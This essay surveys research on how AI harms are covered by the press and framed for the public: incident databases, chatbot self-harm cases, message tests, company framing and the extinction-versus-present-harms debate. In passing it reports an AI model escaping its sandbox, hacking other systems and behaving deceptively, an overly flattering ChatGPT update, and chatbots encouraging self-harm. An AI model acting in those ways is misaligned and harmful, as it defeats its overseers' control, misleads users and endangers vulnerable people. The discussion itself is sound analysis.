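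Mengesha and her co-authors try to separate the three for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They searched the OECD monitor for matching entries, then removed duplicates and general articles that described no specific case. They also estimated how many conversations involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

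| Chatbots and self-harm, United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Separate cases behind the entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Conversations on the subject (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations that went badly (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The estimates suggest that the number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, far less than the almost tenfold growth in coverage shown in the first row, while the average conversation became much safer. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own models to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave worse. After allowing for error, Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59 per cent probability on their conclusion that use is growing while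 harm per conversation falls. Still, the error would have to be very large for harm to have grown as much as coverage.

### Which risks the press writes about

The OECD study follows changes in coverage over time. Two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examine which AI risks the press covers most, and whether the ranking depends on the country or on an outlet's politics. One of them, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), uses English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI and assigned each effect to a category, so one article could fall into several categories.

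| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception, harm to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, damage to mental health, loss of human contact |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
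| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining |

Economic effects alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles. The table leaves out several kinds of risk, including faulty or unreliable systems, because GPT-4o did not classify them well enough. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the examples that people had identified. That is a modest standard, but environmental effects would stay at the bottom of the ranking even if the model missed three in ten of them, because their true share would still be below 3 per cent. Coverage of data centres since October 2024 may have raised that share.

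The top two categories were the same in every region. Societal risks ranged from 43 per cent of articles in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Africa. Content safety varied more in relative terms, and its share in the Middle East, 15.6 per cent, was nearly twice its share worldwide. Existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and least common in Africa.

The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers six countries over the same period. It collected its 12,385 articles in much the same way, so it is not an independent check on the first. Its classification is more reliable, however, and uses the seven categories that Rao and colleagues used for model cards and incidents.

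In the United States and South Africa, the press wrote most often about socioeconomic and environmental harm, which appeared in 37 and 45 per cent of articles respectively. In Britain, Australia, India and Israel, malicious use was the most common topic, appearing in 34 to 39 per cent of articles. Coverage of discrimination and toxicity ranged from 15.5 per cent of articles in India to 26 per cent in Israel. Privacy was the only category in which the differences between countries could easily have been due to chance.

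Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up only 4 per cent of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison, yet it appeared in at least a quarter of the articles in each of the six countries. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because an article can count towards several categories and many articles discuss risks rather than harms. But the gap is large, and it shows that an incident database does not summarise the news. A column predicting that AI will eliminate clerical jobs, for example, may influence many readers without adding an incident to the database.

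The study also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Outlets on the right mentioned malicious use in 43 per cent of their articles, compared with 36 per cent for outlets on the left, and discrimination in 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent. Outlets on the right mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in only 26 per cent of their articles, compared with 40 per cent for outlets just right of centre, so a simple scale from left to right doesn't explain the differences. The figures for the right come from fewer than 500 articles, and the researchers could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had found, mostly missing those behind paywalls.

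Outlets on the right covered discrimination heavily, but they and outlets on the left were often writing about different victims. Outlets on the right reported that chatbots were skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour. Outlets on the left reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant because face-recognition software had picked her out. In the 27-country study, outlets on the right covered existential risk more often than those on the left (9.1 against 6.8 per cent of articles) and the environment less often (0.7 against 2.4 per cent).

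### Fading interest or new events

Both Allaham studies treat nearly three years of coverage as a single period, so they can't show whether interest in any of these risks faded. Downs's theory is also hard to test against a rise in coverage. It allows for "recurrences" long after the public has lost interest, so a new burst of stories could belong to the second stage or the fifth.

His explanation for the decline is easier to test. If people get bored or discouraged, the fourth case of a harm should attract less coverage than the first. A simpler account is that coverage follows events. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who wrote that journalists move on to newer stories unless events keep bringing them back. On that view, a harm stays in the news as long as new events occur, and later cases need not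 get less coverage than earlier ones.

The figures on self-harm support Hayes. The OECD monitor listed eight entries for one case in 2024 and 77 for three cases in 2025, or about 26 per case. Some of the entries were general articles about chatbots and mental health, and four cases is a very small sample. Even so, boredom should have reduced the number of entries per case, but the number tripled. The story continued in January 2026, when Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

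Deepfake scams have stayed in the news in a different way, since a scam already familiar in one country can still be news in another. The AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April 2026 described scams that use the same template across countries, featuring a person or institution that local people trust. The roundup also reported a distinct group of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The scams remained prominent as this new group appeared, although Downs thought that a new problem helps to push an old one out of view.

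Harm from autonomous vehicles is the most likely to have gone through Downs's cycle of rise and decline, but even there the number of stories has probably grown. So for the AI harms with usable figures, coverage is better described as returning with each new event than as following Downs's cycle. The record is still short, since most coverage of chatbots is less than four years old and Peters and Hogwood measured their peaks in decades. The public may also not have reached Downs's third stage, in which people learn what they would have to give up for a solution. A rule that made chatbots noticeably less useful to everyone in order to protect a small number of users would test the public's patience better than anything so far.

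Political disagreement may also help keep some harms in the news. Hayes observed that journalists struggle to make a compelling story out of consensus. Bias in AI systems gives them a dispute to cover, since each side can point to its own victims and answer the other's examples.

If coverage depends on events, harms that don't produce them are at a lasting disadvantage. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged relevant. Because the losses multiply, a harm with a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter reaches the database about half the time, while one with a 50 per cent chance gets there fewer than 2 times in 100. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American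 user is likely to get through. As an example of a harm that is unlikely to, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people for living in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

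## How the framing of a harm changes who acts on it

The borrowers in that example might put their bad luck down to a poor credit record, which leaves them with a private disappointment and nobody to complain to. If somebody shows them that the lender marks down whole postcodes, they have a case of discrimination that a regulator can investigate. The lender's decisions are the same in both accounts, but the frame is different. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a cause, victims, someone to blame and a remedy.

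### Blame, remedy and a reason to act

The political scientist Robert Entman gave the most widely used definition of framing in a 1993 article. A frame makes some aspects of a situation more noticeable than others, and so can define the problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Few messages do all four. A warning that AI could wipe out humanity defines a problem, but it doesn't by itself identify a cause or a remedy.

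The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford (1988) were more interested in how social movements recruit people. They distinguished diagnostic framing, which explains what is wrong and who is responsible, from prognostic framing, which proposes a remedy, and motivational framing, which gives people a reason to take part. Entman's list has no real equivalent of motivational framing. A campaign can persuade people that a problem is serious and that a new law would fix it, but they may still not sign a petition because they don't think their signature would matter.

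The form of a news story can change whom viewers blame for a problem. In work published in 1991, Shanto Iyengar found that viewers held poor people more responsible for poverty after a story about one poor person than after a story about general trends. Journalists like individual cases, so their coverage could lead the public to treat AI harms as personal misfortunes. But the reaction to Adam Raine's death suggests that this doesn't always happen. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until stories about AI and suicide became prominent that August. One likely reason is that the story reached the public through a lawsuit in which Raine's parents blamed ChatGPT's developer.

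### Three accounts of one teenager's dependence

At least three frames fit the case of a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours a day, sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends.

| Frame | Cause | Who must act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's problem | Loneliness, poor habits, too little supervision | The teenager, parents, school, a therapist | Time limits, parental controls, treatment |
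| Design fault | The chatbot flatters, professes affection and never ends a conversation | The developer's product and safety teams, or a court if they refuse | Enforced breaks, crisis detection, no romantic role play with minors |
| Business-model fault | The company earns more when users keep coming back | Executives, investors, legislators | Different targets for staff, a ban on companion chatbots for minors |

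The user, the design and the business model could all contribute to the same teenager's dependence on a chatbot, but each explanation calls for different research. Someone who blames the user would study why most teenagers use chatbots without becoming dependent. A developer could test the design explanation by changing one feature for half its users and seeing whether dependence falls. Testing the business-model explanation requires evidence about decisions, such as records showing that a company kept a feature it knew was harmful because it increased use. Most of that evidence is available only inside the company, so this explanation is the hardest for outsiders to confirm or refute.

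Campaigners frame harms in different ways. Avaaz's campaign page, *The real stories of AI harms*, describes a chatbot that allegedly suggested to a user that killing their parents might get them more screen time. Avaaz asks for restrictions on harmful responses in pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), better detection of users in crisis, and human oversight of conversations with minors. A developer could do all of this and still reward its staff for keeping teenagers online. Trippenbach and his co-authors come closer to the business-model frame when they blame chatbots "optimised for engagement" for damaging family relationships.

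### Which harms people say they would act on

Most of the recent message tests compare different harms rather than different frames for the same harm. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Their 1,063 American respondents each answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important.

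Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. The theme mattered more than the wording, except in mental health, where one message about a therapist chatbot that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme.

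The researchers conclude that people respond more to tangible harms than to abstract ones, but the middle of their ranking doesn't fit this well. Weapons of mass destruction, a severe risk that few respondents can have encountered in daily life, ranked above inequality and mental health. Existential risk could also have come last even if every respondent found it a good reason to sign a petition, because a forced ranking measures only whether they preferred other messages.

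Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026, a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about AI harms, and the Lab then measured their willingness to act. According to secondary accounts, the scores were 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction.

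The top harm's score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab set it to 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows willingness to act relative to the top harm, not the percentage of people who would act, and overall willingness could be high or low. The Lab's earlier plan for the study, posted on the funding site Manifund, was to measure both stated intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. More than a quarter of participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

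The two studies had similar results for extinction but different results for jobs, which ranked first in the American study but reached only 58 in the British one. The American study did not test a message about the environment, which ranked first in Britain, but protests against data centres suggest that such a message might have done well. If the British result holds elsewhere, environmental harm is the most likely to make people act, yet the press seldom covers it and developers' own reporting on it has fallen sharply.

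The organisations behind both tests wanted to build a movement. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people who will respond to messages about AI risk. His co-authors came from Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The team worries about extinction and hopes that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce that risk. Social Change Lab told potential donors that it wanted evidence AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the Lab complained that campaigns over particular AI harms remained scattered and had not grown into anything like the climate movement.

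The Lab asked for $52,750 for its project, but the request had raised nothing on Manifund by early December 2025, so the money for the trial may have come from elsewhere. The Lab's funders over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, and a climate funder might well be pleased that environmental harm came first. Random assignment and a registered plan make it harder to steer a result, but whoever chooses the harms and writes the texts can still influence it.

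### Different frames for the same harm

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a better test of framing in Entman's sense, because it varies the explanation of a single harm, bias in AI systems. The Institute, an American non-profit that researches how to communicate about social issues, ran three online experiments with 7,867 adults. It randomly assigned people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to go straight to the questions, then compared the groups' understanding of AI and support for policies.

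Some of the messages described AI as an "echo" of its training data. When the message linked bias in that data to power in society, people better understood that AI could cause harm. But the Institute warns that readers who think AI echoes the bias of individuals may blame individual programmers. A small change in wording could therefore determine whether people want better training for engineers or regulation of the industry.

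Another metaphor presented AI as an amplifier of society's biases. In interviews, people who had read it suggested government regulation, training for programmers, media literacy lessons for users and notices on systems that use biased data. So the metaphor conveyed a cause but not who should act. Its effect on understanding of harm to people of colour was "marginal", the Institute's term for a result that passes only a looser statistical test. A difference that large could appear up to one time in ten even if the metaphor had no effect.

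The FrameWorks Institute also recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data. Its evidence includes a pilot in which 250 people answered nine questions, read one of five definitions, then answered the same questions again. Their understanding improved, but nobody went without a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The surveys are also old, since the Institute ran the three experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, starting before ChatGPT's release, and published the results in May 2026.

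The report names no funder, but the Institute clearly wants advocates to present AI as a social justice issue, and it counts it as a success when people stop talking about AI taking over. Adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are" reassured some participants who had feared exactly that. A campaigner against extinction risk would consider this reassurance a setback, particularly since an AI system might not need to be conscious to be dangerous. FrameWorks and Seismic both advise talking about present harms, but FrameWorks wants to move the public away from the subject of extinction, while Seismic wants to use present harms to lead people to it.

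### When a severe risk becomes believable

Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, looked for a way to make catastrophic risk convincing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

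In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to justify concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, more details emerged about what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed testing environment), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and no longer thought catastrophic risk was far-fetched.

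Engagious changed more than the incident between rounds. It also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI rejected, and openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. It did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and gives no sample size, so the improvement is suggestive at best. What people like in a focus group can also be a poor guide to what works outside it. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that when researchers tested Facebook advertisements with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, reaching more than 350,000 users, the messages that focus groups had preferred did not perform best.

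Engagious does not say who commissioned the work, but it calls the script in favour of AI's benefits the "opposition script", so the client presumably wanted regulation. Participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Persuading people of catastrophic risk may therefore win the client little extra support for those policies, although it could still affect how urgently people want them.

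A story about an AI harm may not need to be real to be compelling. In a study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only hypothetical story, and the rest came from news reports. Extinction messages usually have no identifiable victim because they describe everyone dying. The low scores for existential risk may therefore be partly due to how campaigners have written about it, and not only to the public's lack of interest.

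### Concern without action

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, which Our World in Data reported in November, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. Hoes and Gilardi also found in experiments that reading about existential risk makes people more concerned about catastrophe. These results are hard to reconcile with part of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of why extinction messages fail. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience.

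The claim about death draws on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defensive about their beliefs. But a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known effects. People who avoid thinking about the subject would also be unlikely to tell a pollster that it concerns them.

The results of the poll and the message tests are compatible, because a question about concern doesn't measure what people would give up. Someone can be very concerned about many things and act on none of them. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, but people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

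The best measurement of the gap between what people say and what they do comes from economists who were not campaigning on the issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why political parties say so little about AI. Their preregistered experiment, funded by the Italian province of Bolzano, included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictional politician, and the rest read nothing. Everyone could then choose one of three petitions and, at the end, follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

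Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Those who signed also differed from those who said they would. Among participants who had read no statement, about a quarter of those who said they would sign chose the petition in favour of AI, but that petition received only 12 per cent of the actual signatures across the whole sample.

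The balanced statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 points. But the statements that were not pessimistic, including the balanced one, lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Hearing both sides may have convinced people that AI needs attention and left them unsure what to ask for.

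The signing rate was 3 per cent in this study and more than 25 per cent in the Social Change Lab trial, which is too wide a gap to give a general estimate of how many people will act. The petitions, countries and dates all differed, and even a small extra step, such as opening another website, can deter many people. Campaigners might gain more signatures by removing a step from the signing process than by improving their message.

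People also need to believe the action is theirs to take. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. In Snow and Benford's terms, they had accepted a diagnosis but supplied a private remedy. People who fear extinction have no obvious place to take their concern. A dispute over a data centre is easier to act on because it usually involves a particular site and a local authority that can refuse permission, so residents who oppose the project know which meeting to attend.

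Social Change Lab reportedly found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were also moved by harms happening now and by concern for others. But anger may do more to spread a campaign than to gather signatures. Neuroscience News reports on a study of online petitions in which posts expressing moral outrage spread further but did not bring in more signatures. Posts about helping others brought in more signatures but did not spread as far. Both findings could hold, because the Lab measured what readers felt and the petition study measured what people wrote.

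### How companies frame harm

Companies that blame harm on bad actors appeal to a belief many people already hold. FrameWorks Institute found that the public tends to see technology as objective and helpful, and so blames the user when something goes wrong, not the company or market that produced the technology. The Institute calls this belief "bad actors, not rigged systems" and argues that it weakens support for regulating the industry. It may have become less common as people have learned more about the companies. In Seismic's 2025 survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did.

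Developers clearly use the misuse frame in their reports on people who abuse their products. OpenAI published a series titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in 2025, and Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that August. Anthropic's cases included a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, and North Korean workers who used it to fraudulently get jobs at American technology companies. In such cases, the wrongdoer is an outsider, the developer investigates, and the usual remedy is to ban the account, improve detection and share information with others who can help.

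Describing extortion and fraud as misuse is largely accurate, since somebody did set out to commit a crime. The description also suits companies that control access to their models. Rao and colleagues found that developers who share models on Hugging Face rarely mention malicious use. Those developers can't ban someone who has already downloaded a model. OpenAI and Anthropic can close an account, so when they report misuse, they can also report what they did about it.

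The misuse frame fits much less well when nobody intended any harm. The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death on deliberate design choices in ChatGPT. In November 2025, OpenAI responded that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It said that its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Lawyers normally raise every defence they can, so the filing is better evidence of what OpenAI thought would work in court than of what its staff believed.

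OpenAI had used a different frame three months earlier, on the day the family sued. In a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations as parts of the model's safety training degraded. This describes a design fault that OpenAI's own engineers would have to fix. The company had been similarly open in the spring of 2025, after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, and it withdrew the update. Companies therefore do admit to faults in their products, at least when they can present the fault as a technical mistake that they are already fixing.

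Developers are more guarded about the business model. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had got what they came for. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that the product was useful, but a teenager who can't stop talking to a chatbot would also return every day.

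## Whether attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms

Some critics think AI companies benefit most when their own technology sounds terrifying. A company that warns about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, looks responsible. The warning also draws the attention of reporters, donors and legislators towards systems that don't exist yet and away from the products the company already sells. According to these critics, bias, surveillance and the treatment of data workers therefore get less attention, less money and weaker regulation than they otherwise would.

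The argument that attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms became prominent in mid-2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That June, an editorial in *Nature* (discussed in *Big bang, low bar*) told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of the argument. The *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, saw such talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad added that politicians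 can use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems.

The worry that attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms is older than ChatGPT. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that popular books have made runaway AI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

Some AI executives have objected to talk of extinction, including Nick Clegg, then at Meta, and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, so such talk probably suits some AI companies more than others. A developer with a reputation for caution may gain from it, while one that expects new rules on powerful models may lose.

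### The case that worries reinforce each other

Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention to extinction can increase attention to other AI risks, because people who take it seriously have to consider many ways AI could go wrong. Their co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Trippenbach and colleagues expect an effect in the other direction, with attention to everyday harms helping to bring about structural rules. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the displacement argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the camps concerned with extinction and present harms had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

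Swoboda and colleagues doubt each step of the displacement argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, gives executives more influence over policy, lets companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

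These examples show that present harms still receive some attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is what the displacement argument is about. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing bias and toxic text from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

### Worry, coverage and resources

Displacement can mean three things. Individuals might worry less about present harms such as bias after reading about extinction, which a survey experiment can test. Newspapers might print fewer stories about those harms, and testing this requires counts of stories over time. Governments, funders and companies might spend less money and staff time on them, and testing that requires records of budgets, staff and agendas.

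Attention to a problem can fall without worry about it falling, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. The Psychologist describes a British study in which people tweeted less about climate change during the pandemic but remained as concerned about it. So even conclusive evidence that people still worry about biased AI would not show that newspapers or legislators still give it attention.

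### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

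Participants in each experiment saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various problems, how likely those problems were within ten years and how significant the effects would be.

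The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines. The P value in brackets is roughly the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
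| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates in the bottom four rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had also displaced concern about present harms. Most of the six are too small to distinguish from chance.

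The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This result deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But Study 3 had no British participants, and it asked everyone to rate every kind of outcome, whereas participants in Study 2 rated only one statement for each. Either difference could have affected the result. Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

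Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but gave both kinds of risk about the same score for impact. Bias and misinformation already exist, so anyone would rate them as likely within ten years. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about which problem people would want a government to address first.

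Displacement involves choosing between problems, but people who rate each problem separately don't have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but they tested for displacement using the separate ratings.

The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines read in one sitting, so they can't show what years of repeated coverage do. Even the control group had probably read about killer AI before. The results are strong evidence against the idea that a story about extinction immediately makes people care less about bias. They provide almost no evidence about institutions, because no participant was deciding what a newspaper should cover or how to divide a budget. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion and lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory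 attention as open questions.

### Space in the news

Before ChatGPT, extinction did not dominate serious coverage of AI in the United States. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, 2026) analysed 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the year before the boom in generative AI, and found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future.

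*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles by whether their main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. During the AI boom, from January 2023, articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police face recognition, increased much more than articles about long-term ones. Most articles did not argue about risk at all.

More stories about present harms do not rule out displacement, because AI coverage as a whole grew so much. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) concludes that almost any subject connected with AI would have received more coverage after November 2022 than before. Stories about bias could have increased and still been fewer than they would have been without competition from extinction risk. The Swedish result is more persuasive because it compares the two kinds of risk, and coverage of present harms grew faster.

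If extinction crowded out other subjects, those subjects should also get less coverage where the press writes about extinction most. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues allows a rough check. Existential risk was most common in articles from Europe and the Middle East. European articles were also more likely than the world average to mention societal risks (52.2 against 50.6 per cent), legal risks (34.3 against 32.9), cognitive risks (16 against 14.2) and unsafe content (11.5 against 8.3). Middle Eastern articles, however, were less likely than average to mention societal and cognitive risks, so the pattern is not consistent. An article can also mention several risks, which makes it easier for their shares to rise together.

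These findings make large-scale displacement in the news unlikely, though none of these studies tests it directly. A better test would use monthly counts, as Rogers and colleagues did for AIDS, to check whether a rise in coverage of extinction predicts a fall in coverage of bias the following month, controlling for the total amount of AI news.

### What happened after the spring of 2023

Grunewald's analysis from late 2023, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely, comes closest to testing for displacement across several institutions. Grunewald works in AI governance and openly sides more with the camp worried about extinction. Grunewald examines whether present harms lost attention during or after the surge of interest in extinction between March and May 2023. The evidence covers policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism.

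Using search data from January 2022 onward, Grunewald estimated how interest in 14 topics changed with interest in extinction, after accounting for interest in AI generally. Ten of the estimates were not distinguishable from zero. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for their work on present harms, rose with interest in extinction, by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations respectively. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. A change of 0.3 is modest, about the distance from the middle of a distribution to the 62nd percentile.

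Grunewald mentions copyright as a possible exception but not AI ethics, although that estimate is also reliably below zero. These two clear losses are both for subjects, whereas the two clear gains are both for critics. One possible reason is that journalists who write about extinction call its critics for comment, which would make them better known without drawing much attention to the harms they study. This could also explain why several critics gained Twitter followers faster after the surge. The estimates also rely on the assumption that no outside event affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald accepts is unrealistic.

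The analysis found that the Ford and MacArthur foundations made new grants in 2023 to groups working on present harms. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so those decisions may have predated the surge in attention to extinction risk. The analysis is evidence only that attention to present harms and funding for work on them did not collapse within about six months.

The policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more extreme dangers. A few days later, Britain held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four round tables on risks concerned subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. But a summit has a fixed number of sessions, and this is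 the clearest case in Grunewald's evidence of one subject taking time that could have gone to another.

### Time in legislatures

Newer studies suggest that extinction risk is not what has distracted American legislators from present harms. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by AI committees in 18 US states. Eleven of the 18 mentioned discrimination or toxic content. None mentioned an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, compared with 48 per cent of the research papers they also examined.

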